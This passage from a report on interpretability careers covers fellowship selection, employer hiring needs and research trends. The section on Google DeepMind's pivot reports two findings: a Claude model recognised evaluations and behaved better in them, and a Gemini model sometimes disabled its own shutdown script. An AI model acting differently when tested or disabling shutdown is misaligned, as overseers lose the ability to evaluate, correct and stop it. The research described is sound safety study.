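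This checking takes up the time of senior staff, who are already in short supply. Suppose a junior working without AI completes one experiment a week, and a senior researcher spends two hours explaining and reviewing it. With AI agents, the junior completes five a week. If each still takes two hours, the senior researcher spends ten hours a week on this junior instead of two. A junior who catches most errors alone might need only half an hour of senior time per experiment, or 2.5 hours a week.

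| | Experiments a week | Senior hours per experiment | Senior hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior without AI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Junior with AI who can't check the results | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Junior with AI who can check most results | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The senior researcher could also give the task directly to an agent. If explaining the task and checking the work takes the senior researcher three hours with an agent and two with a junior, the junior saves only one hour per experiment, which may not justify a salary. Employers would therefore pay more for people who can judge results than for people who can only produce them.

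The argument holds only if judgment remains harder to automate than coding. If AI agents also become good at choosing experiments and finding mistakes, experienced staff's advantage will shrink too. Kidd also pointed out that young people may be better with new tools because they have used them constantly. A fellow who has spent six months directing AI agents could be more useful than an older engineer who avoids them.

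Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected to value Connectors more within two years, because AI would do much of the routine experimental work. Kidd instead predicted that Amplifiers would be the most wanted type in the next year or two. Both expected demand to shift away from the work that most interpretability fellows practise, although employers still wanted Iterators most in late 2025.

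Automation can't explain much of the earlier difficulty in finding jobs. Hobbhahn described an excess of good applicants in 2023, and MATS found three of 18 fellows without employment in December 2024, well before employers expected junior roles to decline. If employers are right, the decline will mainly affect people who finish fellowships between about 2027 and 2030. It could also worsen the supervisor shortage, because employers that hire fewer juniors will have fewer experienced researchers to promote later.

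### What the broader surveys add

For *Survey results* (2025), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI about their hiring. Several said that a short course or fellowship could give enough background to someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. This was the survey's most encouraging result, but it does not apply to interpretability positions because the leaders excluded technical research from their advice.

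The leaders had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. The list includes no technical researchers, which fits the idea that there were plenty of candidates for research posts. But 80,000 Hours did not publish how many people gave each answer or how many of the 38 respondents employed technical researchers, and an organisation that does only policy work would have no reason to mention a shortage of interpretability engineers.

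BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They struggled most to find people who cared about AI risk and could own and lead work independently. BlueDot describes a suitable engineer as someone who has written high-quality code in a demanding workplace, can make good decisions about complex systems and can help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. It describes a suitable research lead as a recognised expert with publications and a strong professional network.

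These profiles combine answers from several organisations, so no single employer necessarily wanted all of these things. The organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies, so some of the shortage may be due to the pay they offered. An experienced engineer who could earn several times as much at a frontier lab needs another reason to join a small nonprofit, which is why these employers put so much weight on motivation.

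BlueDot recommends its own free 30-hour course as a first step. The course could help an experienced engineer who knows little about AI safety. It would do much less for an interpretability fellow who already knows the field but has never led a project.

### What interpretability managers look for

Nanda gave the fullest account from an interpretability employer in the same advice to newcomers. He described hiring as an uncertain bet in which every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit, so managers need evidence that is hard to fake. The best evidence is a public record of completed research. If that record is good enough, interviews may only need to confirm that the candidate can write code and run experiments, and rule out serious problems.

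He lists research taste, experimental design, knowledge of the field, productivity, engineering and scepticism among the things managers want. He also distinguishes two levels of engineering skill. A researcher with basic skill can quickly write and run experiments in a notebook, a document that mixes short pieces of code with their results. A researcher with deep skill can design complex software and work in a large codebase that many people are changing at once.

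According to Nanda, a lack of engineering skill was one of the most common reasons his team rejected otherwise promising researchers. He warned that his study plan for beginners is often enough for a university group, but that most industry labs require significantly more engineering skill. He offered no good shortcut except working in larger codebases and programming alongside experienced people. He expects AI to automate deep engineering more slowly than basic coding.

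Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits a model's activations into separate features, shows why the two levels differ so much. In the version that Anthropic described in 2024, each feature has one weight for reading every activation and another for writing it back. For a layer with 4,000 activations, the number of weights is roughly

2 × 4,000 × number of features.

With 131,072 features, the number Anthropic used for some small models, the SAE would have about 1 billion weights. With 4 million features, it would have 32 billion. Training also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight. At two bytes for each of these four numbers, the smaller SAE needs about 8 gigabytes of memory and the larger one about 256. A single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes can hold only the smaller one.

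A fellow can therefore train the smaller SAE on one machine with a fairly short program. *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability* explains that engineers have to divide the larger one among several GPUs and decide which parameters go where. The science may be the same, but the fellow hasn't practised this engineering.

Google DeepMind wanted a different kind of engineering for its applied interpretability group in 2025. The group was to make methods based on a model's internals work in the systems that serve real users. Its leader, Arthur Conmy, had already solved difficult problems to get such methods running inside code that the company had heavily optimised for speed. Fellows usually don't face these problems because they train probes on saved activations from a downloadable model.

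The group also wanted people who cared more about results than about elegant methods. If a simple probe worked as well as a more sophisticated technique, the group would use the probe. If changing the prompt worked better than either, the group would move to another problem. Someone whose fellowship project was on improving SAEs might have to give them up in the first month.

Google DeepMind warned applicants that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD. The group wanted someone who could complete difficult work without constant help but didn't insist on choosing their own research agenda, which helps clarify what employers mean by independence. A fellowship that encourages people to develop an original research vision may prepare them for the wrong kind of independence.

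Anthropic's scientists and engineers also do overlapping work. Anthropic told applicants for its scientist role that everyone on the interpretability team writes code, runs experiments and interprets results. In January 2026 it still listed some experience of empirical AI research as desirable for an interpretability engineer.

### What a three-month project teaches

The table compares these requirements with what a typical fellow could learn in about three months. The last column is an estimate based on the methods and timescales that Nanda describes, because nobody has tested fellows' skills before and after an interpretability project.

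| Skill | What interpretability employers want | Likely gain from a three-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Familiarity with the main ideas and methods | Large |
| Quick experiments | Fast, reliable coding in notebooks | Large |
| Completed research | Several finished projects, ideally public | Usually one paper or report |
| Scepticism | The habit of trying to disprove one's own results | Moderate, with a good mentor |
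| Research taste | Good choices of problem without guidance | Small |
| Deep engineering | Work in a huge shared codebase or across many GPUs | Very small |
| Production work | Methods that run cheaply in a live system | Very small |
| Supervision | The ability to direct other people's research | Very small |

Nanda's explanation of how people learn research skills accounts for most of this pattern. A researcher who writes a faulty experiment often finds out within minutes or hours. It can take weeks to learn that a line of work should have been dropped sooner, and months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing. In a 12-week fellowship, a person might test 100 small pieces of code but choose only one or two research questions. The mentor often supplies even those, which helps the fellow finish a good paper but gives little practice in choosing questions.

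Fellows can therefore produce impressive work before they are independent. Nanda says that people who are completely new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months in his MATS stream. Such a paper is evidence of ability, but an employer can't tell from it how often the mentor kept the fellow from wasting a week. A longer extension gives the fellow more chances to choose a direction and see how it turns out, but it adds much less engineering experience if the fellow keeps working alone in a small codebase.

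Some of these gaps would be easier to close than others. Employers suggested to Teichman that fellows could share a large codebase, submit changes for review, and use a common computing cluster. This might help with the coordination problems new employees face at a lab, but it would not replace five years in industry or teach the production work that frontier labs do on their private models. Teichman says labs tend to fill those production jobs from their existing engineering staff.

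### Do stated needs become jobs?

These accounts come mainly from people who already run or fund organisations. One reader of the 2024 interviews said that asking them how many Connectors they needed was like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. A Connector who starts a new interpretability organisation could create ten jobs, but no existing employer would have listed that person as a hiring need. Employers also have an incentive to blame hiring problems on a lack of good candidates, even when low pay or a slow hiring process contributes.

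The studies are not fully independent of one another. MATS carried out both sets of interviews, and Kidd's remarks draw on the same contacts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats BlueDot's findings as confirmation of MATS's but warns that the published evidence on technical hiring depends heavily on MATS and Kidd. MATS and BlueDot both run training programmes, so they benefit if employers and funders believe that training is the answer. However, their main finding is a shortage of supervisors, which is a reason to train fewer beginners.

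A reader of the 2025 interviews asked whether anyone had checked the 2024 predictions, noting that it would be bad if the field trained people for jobs that never appeared. MATS replied that it had not formally checked. Its impression was that the three types of researcher still made sense but that demand was shifting between them.

Anthropic's interpretability team allows a partial check. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were about 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on its own team. It had hired ten people in 2023 and expected substantial growth into 2025. If the team has about 40 members in late 2026, as in the middle estimate of interpretability positions, its average growth over those 32 months was

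(40 ÷ 17)^(12/32) − 1 ≈ 38% a year.

The low and high estimates of 25 and 70 members give annual growth of 16% and 70%. Anthropic therefore did hire as it had generally planned, and its team probably grew faster than the 21% a year assumed earlier for the whole field. If all interpretability employers grew at about 40% a year, there would be roughly 1.6 newcomers per opening instead of 2.4. But Anthropic is unusually rich and committed to interpretability, so its growth is a poor guide to that of smaller employers.

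Vacancies are another way to check the demand for seniority. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, while 46%, or about 32, had an explicitly senior title. The other 33 did not clearly indicate a level of seniority. Only 11 roles stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

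The count covers all kinds of work, and some of the senior jobs, such as chief of staff, have nothing to do with interpretability. It also exaggerates the share of senior hiring, because jobs that take longer to fill are more likely to be open on any given day. If senior jobs stay open four times as long as junior ones, 32 senior vacancies reflect the same rate of hiring as eight junior vacancies. Senior jobs would then make up two-thirds of new jobs whose level is clear, not the 89% in the snapshot. That is still a strong preference for experience, consistent with what employers told MATS and BlueDot.

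### Topic, seniority or engineering skill?

Employers' complaints could mean that fellows studied the wrong topic, are too junior, or are weak engineers. A useful test is to imagine a rejected applicant with one good interpretability paper and two years of programming experience, and ask which single change would help them most.

Training fellows in a different topic would probably help the least. No employer described interpretability experience as a disadvantage, and Anthropic asked for some in its scientist role, as did Google DeepMind in its applied role. But Nanda wrote in 2025 that too many people were working on SAEs, and that AI control (keeping a model safe even if it has bad intentions) and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people find hard to judge) were neglected by comparison. A fellow trained in control might therefore face fewer competitors for jobs there,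 but would still need a supervisor and would be no better at working in a large codebase.

Three more years of research, including some experience leading projects, would make the applicant far more attractive to almost every employer in these studies. Another five years of software engineering would help most at the frontier labs and less at a small nonprofit that needs someone to lead research. It could qualify the applicant for Anthropic's engineering jobs even without the interpretability paper, and it would remove one of Nanda's most common reasons for rejecting applicants.

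Employers mainly complained about a lack of seniority, meaning the ability to do good work with little supervision. At the frontier labs, a lack of engineering skill is a second, equally serious obstacle for interpretability fellows. The evidence about seniority comes from several kinds of employer, though much of it reached the public through MATS. The evidence about engineering is narrower but more specific, because it comes from the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

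Interviews with hiring managers are least reliable on which research topics employers want, because managers talk about the posts they are trying to fill. An organisation that had lost interest in interpretability would stop opening interpretability posts, so its managers would have no complaints about interpretability applicants to report.

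## Who left interpretability and why, from individual cases

Two well-known employers moved away from some or all of their interpretability work around 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Apollo Research, which had wanted a bigger interpretability team, later described its work without mentioning one. Most of the researchers whose careers are public stayed in interpretability, at the same employer or a new one. A few other people with interpretability experience moved to different work, and none of them has publicly given a failed job search as the reason.

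Leaving the field isn't in itself a bad outcome. Nanda said in 2024 that MATS scholars often, but not always, want to keep working on the subject they chose there. In 2025 he encouraged people who do interpretability for safety reasons to consider more neglected areas, such as AI control. Someone who takes that advice leaves voluntarily, even if interpretability jobs are scarce at the time.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

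Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the Google DeepMind team had dropped the goal of complete reverse engineering. MATS dates Nanda's growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, and Wiblin wrote when introducing their 2025 interview that Nanda thought the most ambitious version was probably dead.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team judged each new version by how accurately it reconstructed a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make an SAE useful. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, said he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

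The team learned more once it applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to specific tasks. It had expected a detector built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. SAEs were better at finding things nobody was looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person. The team kept using them for that purpose and gave further SAE research a lower priority.

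An experiment at Anthropic also influenced the decision. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. It then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

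new activations = a − c(a_test − a_real)

Here a is the model's ordinary activations, and c sets the strength of the change. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple subtraction, despite the work researchers had put into them. Nanda and colleagues note that the subtraction itself could have made the model behave worse, though they doubt it did.

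The team now starts with a safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. In one study, a Gemini model solving maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

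The team previously focused on work that both used a model's internals and aimed to understand the model. It now accepts work that does either.

| | The aim is understanding | The aim is something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the model's internals** | Finding features and the computations that connect them | Steering a model, or using probes to catch misuse |
| **Doesn't use the internals** | Reading a model's written reasoning | Most ordinary machine learning |

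A researcher on this team who switches from studying features to reading models' written reasoning has left interpretability, as this report uses the term, without changing jobs. A survey of employers or job titles would miss the move.

Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons for changing course. Better models had made it possible to study new problems, such as models recognising realistic tests, which had been largely theoretical before 2025. Interpretability's practical successes had come from partial understanding, and near-complete understanding still seemed far away. The team also thought that AI might match human abilities fairly soon, which would leave less time for research that is slow to produce useful results.

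They deny that they changed course to prove their worth to Google. Employees probably wouldn't admit such pressure in public, but the denial is plausible because Nanda's doubts began more than a year before the announcement. Researchers outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had also made similar arguments.

One reader objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how theirs would be used. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be right, and disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They still want more researchers to choose practical problems, because they think most people in the field already prefer basic science. But they find it hard to tell whether complete reverse engineering is overcrowded.

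### What the change means for people trained in older methods

Much of an interpretability fellow's training is still useful for this work. Nanda says interpretability researchers bring three strengths to other safety problems: they can work with a model's internals, they investigate its behaviour in depth, and they know many ways such investigations go wrong. A fellow who has trained probes could, with little retraining, help monitor a deployed model.

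Experience improving SAEs is worth less than it was, as are projects on toy models or very small language models such as GPT-2 Small. The team now holds these small-model projects to a higher standard because their results may not apply to frontier models. Newcomers often learn on small models because they are cheap to run, so some fellows will have portfolios that the team finds less persuasive.

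The new approach may also bring more competition. Someone with no interpretability training could have solved the shutdown puzzle by reading the model's reasoning. But simple methods need less computing power, so fellows outside the big companies can do more of this research.

The team's existing members seem to have kept their jobs. Rajamanoharan, one of the eight people who announced the change, co-wrote a June 2026 paper with six of the others. Chughtai, another of the eight, wrote in 2026 about the training that gives Gemini its safety properties and about models that learn to obscure their reasoning. People who agreed with the new strategy changed direction voluntarily because their view of the research had changed, but a junior member who still wanted to reverse-engineer networks might have felt forced into it.

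### Where Apollo's interpretability researchers went

Apollo began hiring for interpretability soon after it was founded. *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* (2023) named Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun as leaders of the work, with guidance from co-founder Lee Sharkey. In 2024, Nanda counted Apollo and several university groups as the main places to do mechanistic interpretability outside the frontier labs.

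Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes three interpretability projects. The team was developing a way to split a network's parameters, rather than its activations, into simple parts. It was also testing whether probes could detect deception and designing, for a large donor, a programme to support the whole field. Apollo wanted to enlarge the team and become a centre for interpretability outside the frontier labs, but it needed a major funder. It usually had enough money for about nine months and wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

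Thirteen months later, Apollo Research's announced plans no longer included interpretability. Apollo Research (2026) said it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and planned to invest in research, evaluations, governance and a product for monitoring AI agents. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes work on scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals), monitoring and governance, but no interpretability team. Apollo does not appear to have announced that it closed the team, or why. Some of its staff may still use interpretability methods in other projects.

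Two papers from January 2025 list eight people at Apollo between them, six of whom have publicly moved elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviewed the field, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the method for splitting parameters.

| Researcher | Next employer | Still in interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
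| Lee Sharkey | Goodfire | Yes |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Goodfire | Yes |
| Dan Braun | Goodfire | Yes |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Yes, on a team with a broader remit |
| Stefan Heimersheim | FAR.AI, then Google DeepMind | Probably |
| Jake Mendel | Open Philanthropy | No, he makes grants |

The other two, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Alejandro Ortega, may have stayed at Apollo in different roles. According to FAR.AI's page on Stefan Heimersheim, he left the nonprofit in February 2026 and works at Google DeepMind, but the page does not name his team. FAR.AI's page on Bilal Chughtai also lists Google DeepMind as the current employer.

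Sharkey moved to Goodfire soon after it announced its $50 million funding round in April 2025. In AXRP's *41* (2025), a podcast episode from that June, Daniel Filan introduced Sharkey as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo. Goodfire may have made a better offer, Apollo may have failed to find the funder it wanted, or both. It is unclear whether Apollo's team closed because its leaders left or they left because it was closing.

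Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues took their parameter work with them to Goodfire and published new results in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. At least three of their co-authors were at MATS, so some newcomers were still learning this more ambitious kind of interpretability after Google DeepMind had moved away from it.

Mendel almost certainly left interpretability by choice. Open Philanthropy's *Jake Mendel* gives his start date there as November 2024, a month before Apollo described plans to enlarge its interpretability team. A year later, in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel wrote that the job was more impactful and more enjoyable than he had expected. He was recruiting colleagues at the time, so he had a reason to be positive, but the timing of his move also suggests that he chose it.

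The end of Apollo's team may have hurt newcomers more than it hurt the team's members. Five experienced people took interpretability jobs elsewhere, and if Apollo didn't refill their posts, newcomers had five fewer openings, or about 7% of the 72 estimated for a typical year. The effect was smaller if Goodfire created jobs specifically for them, or if the moves were spread over more than a year.

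### Did Joseph Bloom leave the field?

Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics, then did independent research on the internals of decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions. He joined Nanda's stream for the Winter 2023-24 MATS programme. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, he maintained TransformerLens, a widely used software package for examining language models, and wrote another for SAEs. He co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for interpretability researchers, and now leads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute.

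Bloom says the team is concerned with oversight, including whether people can monitor a model's reasoning and detect scheming. This is broader than interpretability, but the team still uses and builds interpretability tools. Bloom's colleague Sid Black presented one that runs probes and similar methods on a single GPU 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives.

The team's hiring shows a similar mix. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertised a post on the team with a deadline of 7 June 2026. A copy on a recruitment site, *AI Security Institute is hiring a Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists a benchmark for monitoring models' written reasoning, experiments on openly available models, and using probes and SAEs to find misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Someone in that job might spend between a fifth and most of the week on interpretability.

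Bloom therefore broadened his work rather than leaving the field, although a strict count of interpretability positions might exclude his current job. Nothing suggests that he was forced to move. He was already running an interpretability organisation, so it seems unlikely that he became head of a government team because he needed any interpretability job he could find.

His career also shows one way to get such a job. Other researchers could see and use his software, and hiring managers trust that kind of public evidence. But few fellows will have written a package that much of the field uses, so his path is a poor guide to the average fellow's chances.

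### Other routes out of interpretability, and into it

Cody Rushing moved from interpretability to AI control. Conmy lists him as one of three equal contributors to *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 attempt to explain everything one component of a language model does. The other two, Conmy and Callum McDougall, work on interpretability at Google DeepMind. MATS describes Rushing as an undergraduate working on AI control with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that specialises in it. Neither source includes his reason for the move. He was still a student, so he probably wasn't looking for a permanent interpretability job when he switched.

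Marius Hobbhahn wrote several articles on mechanistic interpretability around the time of his 2022-23 MATS fellowship, then co-founded Apollo and became its chief executive. Apollo worked mainly on evaluations but also created interpretability jobs for several years. His move is hard to call an exit, since for a time he employed more interpretability researchers than most people in the field did.

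Some alumni moved into interpretability from other areas. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how models develop during training while he was a MATS scholar in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. He now leads the interpretability organisation Timaeus. Fellows who switch into interpretability after training in another area add to the competition for posts, but a count of interpretability-trained people would exclude them.

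Jason Koeller entered the field with much more experience than a typical newcomer. He had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had been co-founder and chief technology officer of a battery company with more than 20 employees. As an Anthropic Fellow, he built probes to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by a model. According to FAR.AI's page *Jason Koeller*, he now leads a group that uses models' internals to improve safety. He is a clear example of moving from a fellowship project to a related job, but he already had the engineering and leadership experience that employers complain candidates lack.

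### Why failed job searches are hard to see

Only Google DeepMind's team fully explained its change publicly. In the other cases, the cause has to be inferred from dates and job histories.

| Cause | Named cases |
|---|---|
| No job offer | None |
| A grant ended | None |
| The employer closed the work | Possibly the five Apollo researchers who stayed in interpretability |
| A changed view of the research | Google DeepMind's team |
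| A better offer | Probably Mendel; possibly Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun |
| Unknown | Bloom, Rushing and Hobbhahn |

The best evidence that researchers were forced to leave interpretability would be detailed accounts by named people who tried and failed to get an interpretability job, or named accounts of interpretability fellows who moved to capabilities work or ordinary industry. Both are hard to find. The closest evidence is anonymous. For example, one MATS alumnus had spent years applying for AI safety positions, but that person's research area is unknown.

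People have good reason to keep quiet about rejection, since the next employer might read about their failed applications. A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement wrote that "most people pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for explaining the change.

Successful moves are much easier to trace. FAR.AI and Open Philanthropy publish short biographies of their staff, and MATS uses successful alumni to advertise its programme. Even one of these alumni, Jay Bailey, implied earlier rejections when he wrote that since MATS he had got "significantly further in the hiring process" than before. He later worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

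Individual cases can establish that a path exists and show what somebody did to follow it. They can't show how many others tried the same path and failed. Suppose half of all pivots are forced, and people who pivot by choice are ten times as likely to leave a public record. Only one recorded pivot in 11 would then be forced. Mendel, Rushing and Hobbhahn all moved to other work, and none has reported being forced out. Even under these assumptions, the chance of finding no forced pivot among three recorded ones would be

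(10 ÷ 11)³ ≈ 75%.

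## Whether standards fell, from selection rates and published research

"Lower standards" could mean that fellowships admit weaker people, that employers hire weaker people, or that researchers publish weaker papers. A surplus of applicants should raise the standards for admission and hiring. A fellowship with 100 places must take half of 200 applicants to fill them, but it can take the best 5% of 2,000 if its staff can identify them. Employers can do the same, and managers' accounts of selective hiring suggest they did.

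Papers aren't screened the way job applicants are, because anyone can post one online. A newcomer may need a paper before the next round of applications, and may have the job by the time other researchers find its flaws, which can take a year. At the end of one MATS programme, 75% of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. One MATS mentor said that projects with visible results help fellows' careers most, even if the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. A higher hiring bar could therefore lower the quality of published work.

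### Acceptance rates

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The figure comes from its author's unpublished research, but it is plausible. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* reports that Anthropic's fellowship took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, an acceptance rate of at most 1.6%. It also suggests, based on anecdotes, that the median person entering a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference. If so, some fellowships now expect entrants to have the kind of publication that a newcomer might once have hoped to produce during the fellowship.

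MATS accepts a larger share. In Summer 2026 it made 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* A first screen by a language model removed about 10% of applicants. Scores based on application materials then cut the field from 1,991 to 804, and mentors ranked 189 of those. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022 and about 7% of those who completed every stage in Summer 2025.

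These rates exaggerate the number of people competing, because many people apply to several programmes or reapply to the same one. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of its Summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. If 3,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 60 places, every fellowship accepts 2% of them, but 600 people, or 20%, get a place.

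### How strong applicants get lost

Selectors can raise standards only as far as they can judge quality. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, but the figures for the second and third cohorts are higher. The link between applications and ratings would probably be stronger across all applicants, because mentors rated only those who got in.

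MATS's coding test is an example of an imperfect signal. After the Winter 2023-24 programme, Rocket and colleagues said MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* later reported that test scores predicted who got in, but their correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. MATS takes this as evidence against using the test. However, applicants who got in despite a low score presumably had other strengths, which could hide a real benefit from coding skill.

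A simplified example shows what such signals do as applications grow. A fellowship has 120 places, and 5% of its applicants are strong. Reviewers give a high score to 60% of the strong applicants and, by mistake, to 10% of the others. They choose at random among the high scorers, and fill any remaining places at random from everyone else. With 1,200 applicants, 36 of the 60 strong people get a high score, and so do 114 of the others. The fellowship has room for 120 of these 150, so the number of strong people it admits is about

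36 × 120 ÷ 150 ≈ 29.

| Applicants | Strong applicants | Strong people admitted | Strong people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 29 | 31 |
| 2,400 | 120 | 29 | 91 |

The fellowship could admit every strong applicant in all three cases if its judgement were perfect. With these scores, going from 1,200 to 2,400 applicants doesn't improve the cohort and almost triples the number of strong people rejected. A finer score would allow some further improvement, but MATS considers detailed ranking within the top fifth of applicants largely guesswork.

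A cohort can get weaker even as the acceptance rate falls. If none of the extra 1,200 applicants were strong, 270 people would get a high score, but only 36 of them would be strong. The fellowship would then admit 16 strong people instead of 29, although its acceptance rate had fallen from 10% to 5%.

### What unfilled places imply

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, though it doesn't give the number of programmes or places involved. This is evidence against the claim that programmes lowered their standards to fill places. A programme that rejects 97% of its applicants has enough of them to fill every place, so leaving some empty suggests that it keeps to a minimum standard.

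The minimum could still have fallen since 2022, and too few applicants may have met even the lower one. Places can also stay empty for practical reasons, such as late withdrawals or mentors who have time for only one fellow. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports 126 offers and 108 acceptances for the Summer 2026 programme. Mentors had ranked another 63 people on the waiting list, so MATS did not lack acceptable candidates.

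Reviewers may reject strong applicants even when places go unfilled. In the example with 2,400 applicants, 48 of the 2,100 people with low scores are strong. Any one low scorer has only about a 2% chance of being strong, so reviewers might sensibly leave a place empty rather than admit one. If they always do so, they reject all 48 of the strong applicants who scored low.

### Did the fellows get weaker?

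MATS mentors rate fellows on technical knowledge, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. The table combines average ratings from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* with application numbers from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Average rating out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
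|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 878 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 7.52 | 40% |

The ratings show no decline, but the mentors changed between cohorts, and their expectations may have risen or fallen. MATS's other measures don't show whether standards fell either. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between scores for fellows' research plans and mentors' ratings in three cohorts.

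Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that the median MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts. He said that half of the participants could hardly explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS disagreed, saying that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. The ratings above are better described as stable than as consistently increasing. MATS agreed that its mentors increasingly looked for people who could do machine learning research, but considered this an improvement. So fellows may have become better at experiments and less interested in the reasons for AI safety work. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes remembered fewer outstanding people in the eighth, but also fewer very weak ones.

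None of these ratings separates interpretability fellows from the rest. On balance, the evidence suggests that MATS's admission standard for research skill held steady or rose slightly.

### The fashion for sparse autoencoders

Much of the criticism of published interpretability work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate a model's activations, x, as a weighted sum of learned directions, or features:

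x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

For any one input, almost all the weights z are zero. Researchers hope that each direction d matches one human concept, such as legal language. They rely on indirect scores to check this, because nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses.

SAE projects suited newcomers because they could be done quickly and with little compute. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE in about 12 hours on a single GPU. A researcher could change one part of the design, show a slightly better score and write a paper.

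In his 2025 advice to newcomers, Nanda wrote that the field was at "the tail end of a fad" for incremental SAE research. He meant small changes to the design, early demonstrations that SAEs could be applied to something, and papers that picked a task to see how SAEs did on it. He thought such papers had made sense when SAEs might have transformed the field, but he now considered the area oversubscribed and wanted a higher bar. He included some of his own papers in the criticism. He still encouraged people to try substantially different methods, or to use SAEs to investigate a strange behaviour.

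### Simple baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines, and compared SAE-based probes with five baselines, the simpler, ordinary methods that a new one should beat. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then with SAE probes added.

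When training data were plentiful and balanced, the researchers picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the final test fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples. In several other uses, such as finding errors in a dataset, SAEs looked promising until the team tried better baselines. Nanda co-wrote the paper. Google DeepMind's change of direction followed similar disappointing results.

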